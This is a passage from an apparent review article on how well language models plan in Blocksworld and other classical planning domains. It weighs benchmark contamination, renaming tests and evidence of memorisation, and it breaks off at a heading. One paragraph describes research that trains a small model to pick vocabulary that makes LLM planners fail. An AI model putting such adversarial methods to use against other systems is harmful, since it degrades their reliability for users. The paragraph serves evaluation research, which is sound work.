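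These series mainly test whether a model can keep track of a long sequence of simple changes, a skill that written reasoning is known to improve. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions about planning tasks to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models with written reasoning were better at judging which actions are possible and what they change. They improved little at working out which situations are reachable and which facts every plan has to pass through. Gemini 3 Pro is much stronger than those models and may not share this weakness, but the Blocksworld series would hardly reveal it if it did.

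Instances with many deadlocks would be a better test of optimal planning. Slaney and Thiébaux's specialised solver can compute the optimum for up to about 150 blocks, and the model has already produced valid plans for much larger tasks.

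## Contamination of planning benchmarks, and tests on new problems

Bohnet and colleagues generated new instances for their tests, so Gemini 3 Pro couldn't have memorised plans for them. Many other experiments reuse instances that have been public for years. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine language models 93 instances from past planning competitions. They asked whether the models solved familiar problems by reasoning or by recalling solutions from their training data.

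Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking and OpenAI's o1 solved more instances than the other models. The table compares them with the anytime version of LAMA, which had ten minutes per instance.

| Domain | Year of competition | LAMA | Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2000 | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Elevator | 2000 | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Satellite | 2004 | 20 of 20 | 17 | 14 |
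| Tidybot | 2011 | 17 of 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Barman | 2014 | 14 of 14 | 1 | 4 |

The models did best in the oldest domains, as we would expect if they had memorised solutions that people had been copying for decades. But the newer domains are also harder: LAMA's plans averaged about 99 actions in the newer Barman domain, where a robot mixes drinks, and about 10 in the older Elevator domain. Even models without special training in reasoning did well in Elevator. Goebel and Zips interpret this as a sign that the domain was in the training data, but it could also be because carrying one passenger at a time always works there.

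In Blocksworld, LAMA and three of the reasoning models solved all 20 instances, so their plan lengths can be compared on the full set. LAMA's plans averaged 26.9 actions, o3-mini's 18.5, o1's 19.3 and Claude's 20.0. LAMA's plans were therefore at least 45% longer than necessary. This is surprising for a ten-minute search on instances that need only about nine moves on average. One possible explanation is that the published figure refers to LAMA's first plans rather than its last. Even the crude procedure of taking every tower apart usually gives plans only 22% longer than the optimum, and at that rate it would have averaged at most 23 actions here, fewer than LAMA.

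The comparison also shows that neither o1 nor Claude can have simply recalled optimal plans for all 20 instances. Because o3-mini's shorter plans were valid, o1's plans contained at least 0.8 unnecessary actions on average, and Claude's at least 1.5.

### What the training data could contain

Training data can contain material about a planning task at several levels of generality.

| Material in the training data | What a model could do with it | Does a large, fresh instance prevent this? |
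|---|---|---|
| The instance file | Recognise the problem, but not solve it | Yes |
| A plan for the instance | Recite the plan | Yes |
| A plan for a near-duplicate | Change the names or a few steps | Almost always |
| The domain file | Know the actions without relying on the prompt | No |
| A description of a solution method | Solve any instance in the domain | No |

In planning competitions, competitors submit their planners before the organisers run them on problems the competitors haven't seen, as Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, a set of guidelines for testing language models on planning. The organisers therefore had to write new domains for every competition. Researchers kept using the old instances afterwards. This did little harm with a planner like LAMA, which stores nothing between tasks, but a language model may have been trained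 on the instances and their solutions.

The Blocksworld instances from the 2000 competition were about 25 years old when Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5. Plans for them are also public, including the planner Madagascar's 238-action plan for a 40-block instance. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the guidelines, warns that solutions to competition problems are accessible through online planning resources, and cites one such resource from 2016.

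Problem collections made for language models are also public. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) released the problems and testing tools from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* in February of that year, when models produced valid plans only about 3% of the time. The same group then developed PlanBench. Publishing the problems lets others repeat the tests, but it also lets companies collect the problems as training data. Sometimes the solutions were online before the benchmark existed. According to Katz and colleagues, the puzzles in a popular test based on the 24 Game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, were taken from a website.

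### How many Blocksworld problems there are

The number of possible Blocksworld problems follows from a simple count. To arrange n blocks, line them up in one of n! orders and cut the line into k towers. The line has n − 1 gaps, and making k towers takes k − 1 cuts. The order of the towers on the table doesn't matter, so each arrangement appears k! times. The number of arrangements with the hand empty is therefore

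A(n) = Σ C(n − 1, k − 1) · n!/k!, summed over k = 1, …, n

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the cuts. Any arrangement can be the start and any can be the goal, so there are A(n)² pairs.

This count treats two problems as different even if they differ only in the blocks' names. A model might solve one by changing the names in a stored plan for the other. Renaming n blocks can turn one pair into at most n! pairs, so dividing the count by n! gives a lower bound on the number of structurally different pairs.

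| Blocks | Arrangements | Pairs of start and goal | Pairs with different structures, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73 | 5,329 | 223 |
| 5 | 501 | 251,001 | 2,092 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 957 million |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | 4.4 × 10²² |

Even if a model had memorised plans for a million different ten-block problems, far more than anyone is likely to have published, a random new problem would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing its structure with one of them. With 20 blocks, the chance would be negligible. But PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks use at most five blocks, and a few thousand plans could cover every possible structure of that size.

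The number of blocks can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Katz and colleagues describe tests with up to 20 blocks in which no plan has more than ten actions. Such a plan can move at most five blocks, so the problem may be no harder than a small one. They recommend checking that larger test instances need longer plans. They also warn that problem generators can produce the same structure twice under different names, so a random split may put equivalent problems in both the training and test sets.

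Some games have too few possible problems to generate new ones. The 24 Game has only 1,820 combinations if its numbers run from 1 to 13, as on playing cards. In *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025) use Countdown, a more general game in which both the starting numbers and the target vary. They found that newly generated Countdown problems remained extremely difficult for methods based on language models, unlike problems from the 24 Game. This could be because models had memorised answers to the 24 Game, or because the Countdown problems are harder.

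Testing a model on fresh instances rules out recall of the whole plan, but the model may still have learned from similar problems how to solve them. Public generators exist for more than 60 planning domains, and a company could use them to produce millions of Blocksworld problems for training. The model would then probably learn a procedure that also works on new instances. Even a very long plan consists mostly of familiar fragments, such as lifting a block and putting it on the table, and the model could have learned from other plans how to combine them.

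### Looking for evidence of memorisation

Researchers with access to a model's training data can search it for the test problems and their plans. The companies behind Claude, Gemini and GPT don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't do this for the models in most of these comparisons.

Even with access to the training data, matching text is a poor way to find copied plans. Ten-block plans often contain a fragment such as "unstack x from y, put down x, unstack y from z", and ten block names allow only 720 versions of it, so many unrelated plans will share one. A search for exact text can also miss a copy if someone has renamed the blocks or translated the plan into English. A match with a whole long plan is much more informative, especially if the instance has many other equally short plans.

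Another method is to give the model the beginning of a file and see whether it can reproduce the rest. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of each domain file and compared its continuation with the original. They measured overlap by looking for matching ten-token sequences, allowing up to four differences and ignoring standard PDDL words and variables. The average overlap was 0.47 for domains from earlier studies and 0.04 for those in their own collection.

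Katz and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as proof that leading models have memorised the PDDL. The test used one older model, and domain files rather than instances or plans. Parts of a domain file are also predictable, so a model that has learned how Blocksworld works could write that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block, without having memorised the file. The low figure doesn't prove that the other domains were new to GPT-4 either, because Hu and colleagues collected them from public repositories and past competitions. They acknowledge that they can't completely rule out contamination.

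The same method would work better on instance files, because nobody can work out a random arrangement of blocks from a file's first few lines. If the goal is a single tower of ten blocks, there are about 3.6 million possible orders. A model that gave the right one without seeing the goal in its prompt would almost certainly have memorised it. But the test wouldn't show whether the model remembered a plan, which it could have read elsewhere even if it couldn't complete the file.

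Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to the text of public and fresh instances. This requires access to those probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and instances that are otherwise similar. Shuffling the facts in a public instance file produces a close match. The order of the facts doesn't change the problem, so a model that consistently assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions was probably trained on the file. For plans, the best comparison is with other optimal plans for the same instance, because a model that plans well would assign a higher probability to any short, valid plan than to a poor one.

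Some benchmark creators add a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters, to their files so that developers can search for it and exclude those files from training. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on at least one of those files. But the string doesn't help when somebody copies a plan without it, and the competition files from 2000 were released before this practice began.

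These methods look for particular texts, so they can't show whether a model has learned a general procedure. They also can't show that a memorised plan made the model's answer shorter.

### Comparing plan lengths on public and fresh instances

Researchers could test more directly whether memorisation shortens plans by comparing a model's plans for public instances with its plans for new, equally difficult ones. In Blocksworld, they could generate several new instances for each public one, matching its number of blocks, number of misplaced blocks and optimal plan length. Slaney and Thiébaux's solver can calculate the optimal length.

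The test would use Bohnet and colleagues' optimality gap, which is the percentage by which a valid plan exceeds the optimal length. It would subtract the average gap on public instances from the average gap on fresh ones. If plans for the public instances are clearly closer to optimal, the model has probably memorised some short plans. If they are clearly further from optimal, it may have memorised poor ones, such as Madagascar's. If there is little difference, the short plans probably come from a procedure or from planning based on the description, but the test can't distinguish between those two.

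The classical planner LAMA would be a useful control because it stores nothing from earlier instances. If its plans are also closer to optimal on the public instances than on the new ones, the new ones are probably harder in some way that the matching didn't control for.

Suppose a model's plans are on average 4% too long for 50 public instances and 15% too long for 50 fresh ones, while LAMA's are 30% too long for both. If the excess has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across instances, the standard error of the difference between the model's averages is 3 points. The model's 11-point gap would then be strong evidence of memorisation, but a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Using 500 fresh instances would reduce the standard error only to about 2.2 points, because there would still be just 50 public ones.

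Researchers would also need to report success rates. Memorisation might help a model solve difficult public instances that it would otherwise fail, and its plans for these might be longer than its other plans. The average excess on public instances could then rise even though memorisation was helping. The competition's quality score avoids this problem because failed instances score zero, but the score doesn't show whether a difference comes from plan length or from success rates.

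Nobody seems to have published a comparison of results on public and fresh instances. Goebel and Zips used only public instances, as did Göbel and colleagues in the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. Bohnet and colleagues used only fresh ones, as did Corrêa and colleagues for their 360 tasks. Combining these results wouldn't provide the comparison, because the studies used different models, prompts and kinds of instance.

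A plan's excess length is a clue to how the model produced it. Part of the guidelines seems to argue against measuring this. Katz and colleagues call it "meaningless" to measure how often a planner finds optimal plans if it can't guarantee them. That makes sense for the competition's Optimal track, which disqualifies a planner that returns a plan longer than optimal, but the aim here is not to certify the model as an optimal planner.

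Other parts of the guidelines support the comparison. For systems that generate plans until a checker accepts one, Katz and colleagues recommend reporting how often the system succeeds and how much computation it uses. They also want researchers to rule out overlap with the training data, for example by using fresh instances, before making broad claims about planning. They consider the objection that contamination is inevitable and that researchers should just use harder, more realistic tests. They agree that tests have to be robust to memorisation, but argue that failures on realistic tasks are hard to interpret because these tasks often lack a reliable way to check answers and mix planning with other skills.

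### Changing the rules of a familiar domain

A new rule can make a familiar procedure fail. In the four-block task from PlanBench, yellow is on orange, red is on blue, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan takes four actions and puts yellow on the table. If a new rule says yellow must never touch the table, that plan fails, and so does the procedure of taking every tower apart. The shortest valid plan then takes six actions, which move red to the table, yellow onto blue and orange onto red. A model that has memorised the usual plan or procedure has to change it to follow the new rule.

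*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) adds constraints to planning problems partly to counter contamination. It reports that the constraints worsened the models' difficulties with larger problems. The models may have depended on familiar solutions, but a constraint can also make planning harder. A fair test would compare constrained and unconstrained instances with the same optimal plan length and a similar number of interactions between blocks.

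### Tests in invented domains

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and three other older models did about as well in two invented domains, LoadBalancing and Hospital, as in three classical ones. The table gives, for each domain, the average success rate over all 24 combinations of model and prompt, and the best combination.

| Domain | Optimal plan lengths | Average success | Best combination |
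|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–14 | 30.2% | 62.5% |
| Gripper | 5–29 | 46.4% | 100% |
| Logistics | 9–63 | 30.2% | 100% |
| LoadBalancing (new) | 3–8 | 55.7% | 87.5% |
| Hospital (new) | 2–11 | 27.6% | 50% |

The comparison is less even than the averages suggest, because the plans in the new domains are much shorter. One combination solved all eight solvable Logistics tasks, including one that needs 63 actions. None of the 24 combinations solved more than half of the Hospital tasks, and all 24 failed on two Hospital tasks whose optimal plans have 6 and 9 actions. Familiarity may have helped in Logistics, where long plans repeat the same steps for each package. In Hospital, moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, so one step can interfere with another. Blocksworld also has this kind of interference, and these older models did almost as badly there despite all the published material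 about it, so familiarity alone wasn't enough.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three domains that had not been public before. In Orrery, turning one wheel of a clockwork solar system forward by one position turns a connected wheel back by one. In Cisterns, water flows one unit at a time between connected tanks, but only if the source holds at least two units more than the destination. In Qubit Routing, the planner swaps neighbouring qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer, until the pairs that need to interact are next to each other.

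For these tasks, the model wrote a program for each domain that estimates how many actions remain, and a computer-checked proof that the estimate never exceeds the true number. The planner LeanPlan, not the model, then found optimal plans by using A\* with this estimate. In Orrery, for example, each action moves two wheels one position each. If three wheels are 3, 2 and 1 positions away from where they should be, the total is 6, so at least three actions are needed. The model's program halves this total and rounds up.

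Pereira and colleagues compared LeanPlan with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that uses general methods instead of estimates written for each domain. The comparison helps distinguish failures caused by unfamiliar tasks from failures caused by hard ones, because harder tasks should lower both planners' success rates, while unfamiliar tasks should lower only LeanPlan's.

| Tasks | LeanPlan solved | Scorpion solved |
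|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains, 900 tasks | 281 | 221 |
| Orrery, 90 tasks | 20 | 18 |
| Cisterns, 90 tasks | 25 | 26 |
| Qubit Routing, 90 tasks | 22 | 7 |

LeanPlan solved 27% more tasks than Scorpion in the competition domains and 31% more in the new ones, so there is no sign that the model relied on having seen the domains before. However, each lead depends heavily on one domain. LeanPlan's lead in the competition domains falls to 9% without Spanner, and the two planners are almost equal in the new domains without Qubit Routing, at 45 tasks to 44. Qubit Routing is also the least new of the three new domains. Its domain file and tasks were unpublished, but the model may have learned useful ideas from the large literature on moving qubits with as few swaps as possible.

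The model also had far more help than in a direct test of planning. For each new domain, it could use 20 training tasks, run the planner and revise its program after failures. Across all 13 domains, it averaged 70 minutes and about ten versions of the program per domain. In Cisterns, the program relied on assumptions that were true of all the training tasks but not of three test tasks. LeanPlan detected this and did not use the program on those three.

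These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can work out useful facts about a new domain from its description and examples, which would be hard to explain as recall of memorised plans. They don't show that it would write short plans if asked directly. LeanPlan found optimal plans for 67 tasks in the new domains, so researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to a language model without the planner and counting the unnecessary actions in its plans. They would need a model trained before the tasks become public, since Pereira and colleagues intend to release them.

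## Renaming and rewording the problem

A model may fail in an invented domain because the domain is unfamiliar or because it is harder. Renaming a familiar domain removes this ambiguity, since the renamed problem has the same structure and the same shortest plans. If a model does worse on the renamed problem, the difference must come from the words or from chance.

### One action under two sets of names

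The table shows Blocksworld's pick-up action with its usual names and with the labels from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026).

| | Usual names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick-up x | act1 x |
| Conditions | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | pred3 x, pred1 x, pred5 |
| Becomes true | holding x | pred2 x |
| Becomes false | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | pred3 x, pred1 x, pred5 |

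The right-hand column still contains the whole rule, but a reader has to look up what act1 does and remember it. A reader of the left-hand column hardly needs the rule, because anyone who knows what picking up means can guess that the hand is no longer empty afterwards.

A classical planner always works in the second way. It decides whether an action is applicable by checking whether certain facts belong to the current state, however they are spelled. LAMA's landmarks and relaxed plans also depend only on which actions need or change which facts. Translating the names back turns any plan for the renamed task into an equally long plan for the original, so the optimal length is the same. The names could matter only incidentally, for example if a program broke ties alphabetically.

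The technique is older than language models. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the planners didn't depend on knowing particular domains.

### From GPT-4 to o1

Mystery Blocksworld, PlanBench's renamed version of Blocksworld, replaces the original terms with real words that have unrelated meanings. Picking up becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block on the table is a "planet". Another version uses random strings. The table shows how often three OpenAI models produced valid plans for 600 instances with three to five blocks. None of the prompts included a solved example.

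| Model | Usual names | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-mini (2024) | 56.7% | 19.2% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes came from matching patterns, since reasoning should still work when names change. Two of their other results complicate this. GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary instances when the prompt was in English but only 106 when it was in PDDL, although the PDDL version kept names like "pickup". Rewording a problem can therefore halve a model's score even when the problem is still recognisable. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) later gave GPT-4 the key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into Blocksworld. If the new names had merely hidden the model's knowledge of Blocksworld, the key should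 have restored most of its score, but GPT-4 reached only 10%.

OpenAI's o1 models, trained to reason at length before answering, were the first to recover a substantial part of the loss. Mystery Blocksworld was public by then, so Valmeekam and colleagues generated new random strings in case o1 had seen the old names in training. The lower score on the new strings may not be due to memorisation, because the prompt also changed from English to PDDL, which had hurt GPT-4 even with the usual names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* also reports a loss in Logistics, where o1-preview's success rate fell from 94% to 52% after renaming.

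Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld instance each. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although no one had asked them for a short plan. Optimal plans for instances this small are therefore not evidence of memorisation, whether or not the instances are renamed.

### 360 tasks with random names

Corrêa and colleagues ran the largest test of renaming on recent models. They first published the study in November 2025, and the 2026 revision includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Spanner, Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies), Floortile (robots painting a floor), Miconic (a lift), Rovers (planetary exploration) and Transport (delivering packages).

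Each task has a standard version and a version in which random strings replace the names of all actions, facts and objects. The models had one attempt at each task, and the planners had 30 minutes. VAL checked the models' plans.

| System | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Renamed tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 | −26% |
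| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 | none |

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without o1's kind of training, solved 20 standard tasks and none of the renamed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many renamed tasks as the best planner. Overall, it solved 14 fewer renamed tasks than standard ones, but chance may explain part of that gap, since the model answered each prompt only once. It solved four more Transport tasks after renaming, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 renamed Blocksworld tasks compared with 35 standard ones.

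In this study, Corrêa and colleagues mainly measure coverage, the number of tasks solved, so their comparison of the models with the planners gives little information about plan length. They show how the lengths of the models' plans are distributed, but they don't compare them with the lengths of the planners' plans for the same tasks.

Their figures allow one such comparison, and it favours the planner. GPT-5 solved one of the lift tasks in 1,729 actions. LAMA solved all 45, and its longest plan had 1,438 actions, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 actions longer than LAMA's for the same task. No task has more than 470 passengers, so getting in and out should account for at most 940 of GPT-5's actions. The other actions were probably nearly 800 separate trips between floors, as would happen if the lift carried most passengers one at a time.

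### Whether recognising the domain helped

In its reasoning text, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the renamed Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport domains from their structure. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

The model lost seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven in the others. If it had relied on remembering the domains, it should have lost far fewer in the four it recognised.

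| Model | The four domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised: standard → renamed | The other four: standard → renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (−7%) | 141 → 134 (−5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 (−13%) | 128 → 112 (−13%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (−41%) | 132 → 109 (−17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 (−76%) | 107 → 81 (−24%) |

Recognising the domain therefore gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no visible advantage. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability is "not reducible to domain recall", and the 134 renamed tasks it solved without naming the domain are good evidence for this.

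Given the other models' results, however, recognising the domains may still have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share of their tasks in the first group than in the second. The first four domains may simply be harder to handle under unfamiliar names, perhaps because the second group includes domains like Spanner and Childsnack, where plans repeat the same few steps. If so, we would expect Gemini 3.1 Pro to lose more in the first group too, and recognition could be why it didn't. To test this, researchers would need to know whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also recognised the domains, but Corrêa and colleagues report on recognition only for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

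The absence of a domain's name from the reasoning text is also weaker evidence than its presence, because a model could apply a familiar method for lifts without writing that the problem resembles a lift.

### What taking every tower apart implies for plan length

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often took every tower apart before building, even when parts of the goal were already in place. The length of such a plan follows from the number of towers. Suppose there are n blocks in s towers at the start, and the goal arranges all of them in g towers. Every block except the bottom one in each starting tower has to come down, and every block except the bottom one in each goal tower has to go up. Each move takes two actions, so the plan has

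L = 2(n − s) + 2(n − g)

actions. With 20 blocks, four starting towers and four goal towers, that makes 64. On random instances, plans of this kind are only about a fifth longer than optimal, so this habit is compatible with beating a general planner on length.

Researchers could also use the formula to detect the habit easily without the reasoning text, by calculating L for each of the 45 Blocksworld tasks and counting how many of the model's plans have exactly that length. The same calculation works for the renamed tasks, because renaming doesn't change the number of towers.

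### Renaming a few words at a time

Debnath and colleagues, whose labels appear in the first table, tested a model repeatedly on the same 40 small Blocksworld instances, replacing more of the names of actions and facts each time. They reported results in October 2026 for Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024 that was not trained for long reasoning.

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
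|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model solved 27 of the 40 instances with the usual names and 16 with entirely new names. With so few instances, the differences between neighbouring columns mean little. The 95% confidence intervals are 52% to 80% for the first column and 26% to 55% for the last, so they overlap slightly.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. Every instance kept its optimal plan length, which rules out a change in the difficulty of the problem itself. But lost recall may also have contributed to the decline. The familiar names that make a problem easy to read could also trigger recall of Blocksworld plans from the training data.

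The model never declined to answer. With more new names, it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions weren't met. These errors suggest trouble interpreting the new rules more than trouble planning, although a model that plans badly can make them too. A model that interpreted the new rules correctly but no longer had a good method would more often write a sequence of permitted actions that didn't reach the goal, or a valid plan with unnecessary steps.

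Another test in the same paper makes the size of the decline uncertain. On separately generated sets of 40 instances, the same model solved 30% with the usual names and 35% with meaningless ones. Because the sets contained different instances, this comparison is less controlled than the gradual one. Still, the model solved 30% of one set with the usual names and 67.5% of another, so the result depends strongly on the choice of instances.

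### Lost recall or harder reading

A drop in performance after renaming can mean that the model lost access to something it had memorised, or that it was working the plan out but unfamiliar symbols made this harder. People have the second problem too. Someone who can multiply 17 by 24 will be slower and make more mistakes if arbitrary shapes replace the digits.

If the drop in accuracy came mainly from lost recall, it should be about equally large for any set of names that hides the domain. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* with 300 four-block problems and 15 sets of names. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, solved 96% of the problems with the usual names and between 5% and 47% with new names, depending only on which words were used.

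The model scored lowest with words that suggest a different but coherent activity, such as legal proceedings, or with pairs of opposites like "plant" and "harvest". It did better with abstract or unrelated words. This fits the second explanation, because a coherent set of misleading words suggests wrong rules that the model has to keep overriding. Lost recall does not easily explain the difference, since both kinds of words hide Blocksworld.

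More reasoning can sometimes make up for confusing names. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a system that uses language models to plan for robots, Mystery Blocksworld was harder for Qwen3-32B than randomised names were. The misleading words made the model's reasoning longer, and it solved more than 70% of the instances only with a higher limit on reasoning. If the model had needed a memorised plan that the words kept it from recalling, raising the limit wouldn't have been enough.

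Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, went further and trained a small language model to choose names that make planning fail. The small model proposes a set of names, the model under attack tries to solve a task written with them, and the small model receives a reward if the plan fails. The names it learned to choose lowered planning success by over 70%, even on fairly easy tasks. The attacked models still seemed to understand the domain to some extent, but they reasoned worse and corrected fewer of their own mistakes. This suggests that odd names interfere with using the rules as well as with learning them. The models may still have failed because they could no longer recall relevant training data, since the most harmful names may also be the ones that best prevent a model from recognising the domain.

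Results on models that write planning programs are mixed. GPT-4o's programs in the GenePlan experiments failed on every task after renaming. But Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, found that language models sometimes wrote better programs when a fact such as "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)". They see this as evidence against models depending on the meanings of words and on memorised solutions. The result also fits the explanation that renamed problems are harder to read, because a model that writes a program has to work out the rules only once, whereas a model that writes a 100-action plan has to apply the unfamiliar names correctly 100 times.

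These results make it likely that reasoning models' scores drop largely because the reworded problems are harder to read. For earlier models such as GPT-4, it remains plausible that scores drop partly because the models can no longer recall memorised training data. The size of the percentage drop is a poor estimate of how much a model had memorised, since the same model can lose half of its score or nearly all of it depending on the replacement words.

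### Why a small drop is compatible with procedure recall

A small drop is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises the renamed Blocksworld only has to translate the actions to use a procedure it already knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the domain and solved 31 renamed tasks, compared with 34 standard ones. We would expect this result if the model recalled a procedure and occasionally made a mistake in translation, but planning from the description could produce the same figures.

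Blocksworld may even be easy to recognise when its names are replaced with random strings. QwQ-32B recognised it under only one of the 15 sets of names, and that set consisted of random strings. The model then used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with typically 15,000 to 20,000 for the other sets. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. Random strings also have no meaning to distract the model from the problem's structure.

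Changing the problem's structure, but not the decisions the model has to make, would disguise it better than random strings or the graph terms that Bohnet and colleagues used. For example, researchers could split each lifting action into two, so that the hand first has to reach for a block and can then only grip it. Each move would take three actions instead of two, so optimal plans that end with an empty hand would be exactly one and a half times as long. The domain would no longer have its four well-known actions, although a capable model might still recognise it.

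### Comparing plan lengths before and after renaming

Success rates alone can't show whether a model uses the same method before and after renaming. Comparing plan lengths could help, because renaming doesn't change an instance's optimal plan length. Each instance would serve as its own control, so researchers wouldn't have to match public instances with equally difficult new ones.

| Valid plans after renaming | Length of the plans | Likely explanation |
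|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Unchanged | The model uses the same method but makes more mistakes with the new names |
| Fewer, or about as many | Longer | The model has lost an efficient method or memorised plans |
| About as many | Unchanged | The model's method doesn't depend on the names |

In the 20-block example, taking every tower apart requires 64 actions; suppose the optimal plan has 52. If a model's plan has 52 actions with the usual names and 64 with random strings, the model has probably fallen back on taking every tower apart. If the plan has 52 actions both times, the model's better method still works without the usual names, though it could still be a learned procedure.

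Researchers would have to compare only instances that the model solved in both versions, and run each version several times to measure how much plan length varies between runs. They would also have to allow for the bias towards short plans that comes from counting only valid ones. This bias would grow if unfamiliar names caused more mistakes per action, so a small decrease in length could be an artefact, while an increase would be more convincing because the bias works against it.

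This test would be most useful on the experiment that started the debate. In group 10–20, Claude Haiku 4.5's direct plans averaged 27.4 actions, about ten fewer than the anytime planner's. The instances are public, but to reuse a memorised plan after renaming, the model would have to recognise both the domain and the particular arrangement of blocks. That would be very difficult if the researchers also shuffled the order of the facts. If the model's plans for the same instances still averaged about 27 actions, memorised plans would be a very unlikely explanation for its advantage. If they grew to the planner's length or beyond, the familiar wording would be part of the reason the original plans were short.

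## Models with known training data, and evidence from inside the model

Anthropic hasn't published Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, so outsiders can only infer what the model might have recalled. Some researchers avoid this problem by training their own models on plans from a classical planner. They know every plan these models have seen and can test them on problems that weren't in the training data.

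### PlanGPT

Rossetti and colleagues introduced one such model, PlanGPT, in 2024. It is similar in design to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but was trained only on planning problems, with a separate version for each domain. For each version, a generator produced 70,000 problems and a planner called LPG found several plans for each problem. The researchers gave the objects random names so that the model wouldn't learn anything from the numbers in names like "truck1".

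PlanGPT's input contains the initial state and the goal, but not the conditions and effects of the actions, so it can't plan from a description of the actions. If it solves a new problem, it must be using something it learned from the training plans.

Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, tested seven versions of PlanGPT on competition problems and compared the plans with those from a greedy search and an A\* search. They scored the plans with the competition's quality score, calculated relative to the shortest plan found by PlanGPT or either search.

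| Domain | PlanGPT: solved | PlanGPT: average score | Greedy search: solved | Greedy search: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Depot | 85% | 0.83 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Floortile | 97% | 0.96 | 34% | 0.30 |
| Driverlog | 80% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.99 |
| Logistics | 43% | 0.37 | 100% | 0.99 |
| Satellite | 60% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Zenotravel | 90% | 0.78 | 100% | 0.93 |

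In Blocksworld, the greedy search's score corresponds to plans about two-thirds longer than the best ones. PlanGPT's plans were never longer than the greedy search's, and most were close to optimal. A\* found optimal plans for 80% of the problems, and PlanGPT had the best plan for the other 20%. PlanGPT's overall score of 0.97 therefore implies a score of about 0.96 on the problems A\* solved, or plans roughly 4% longer than optimal.

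Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that PlanGPT is no better than a greedy search, because its scores over the seven domains add up to 5.02 and the greedy search's to 5.36. Much of this gap comes from problems PlanGPT didn't solve, but in Driverlog its valid plans were also about one and a half times as long as the best ones. Its clearest advantages in plan length were in Blocksworld and Depot, which both involve stacking. This fits the earlier evidence that general planners often produce long plans for stacking problems.

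The study doesn't include LPG, so it can't show whether PlanGPT's plans were shorter than the ones it had learned from.

### A model that beats its teacher

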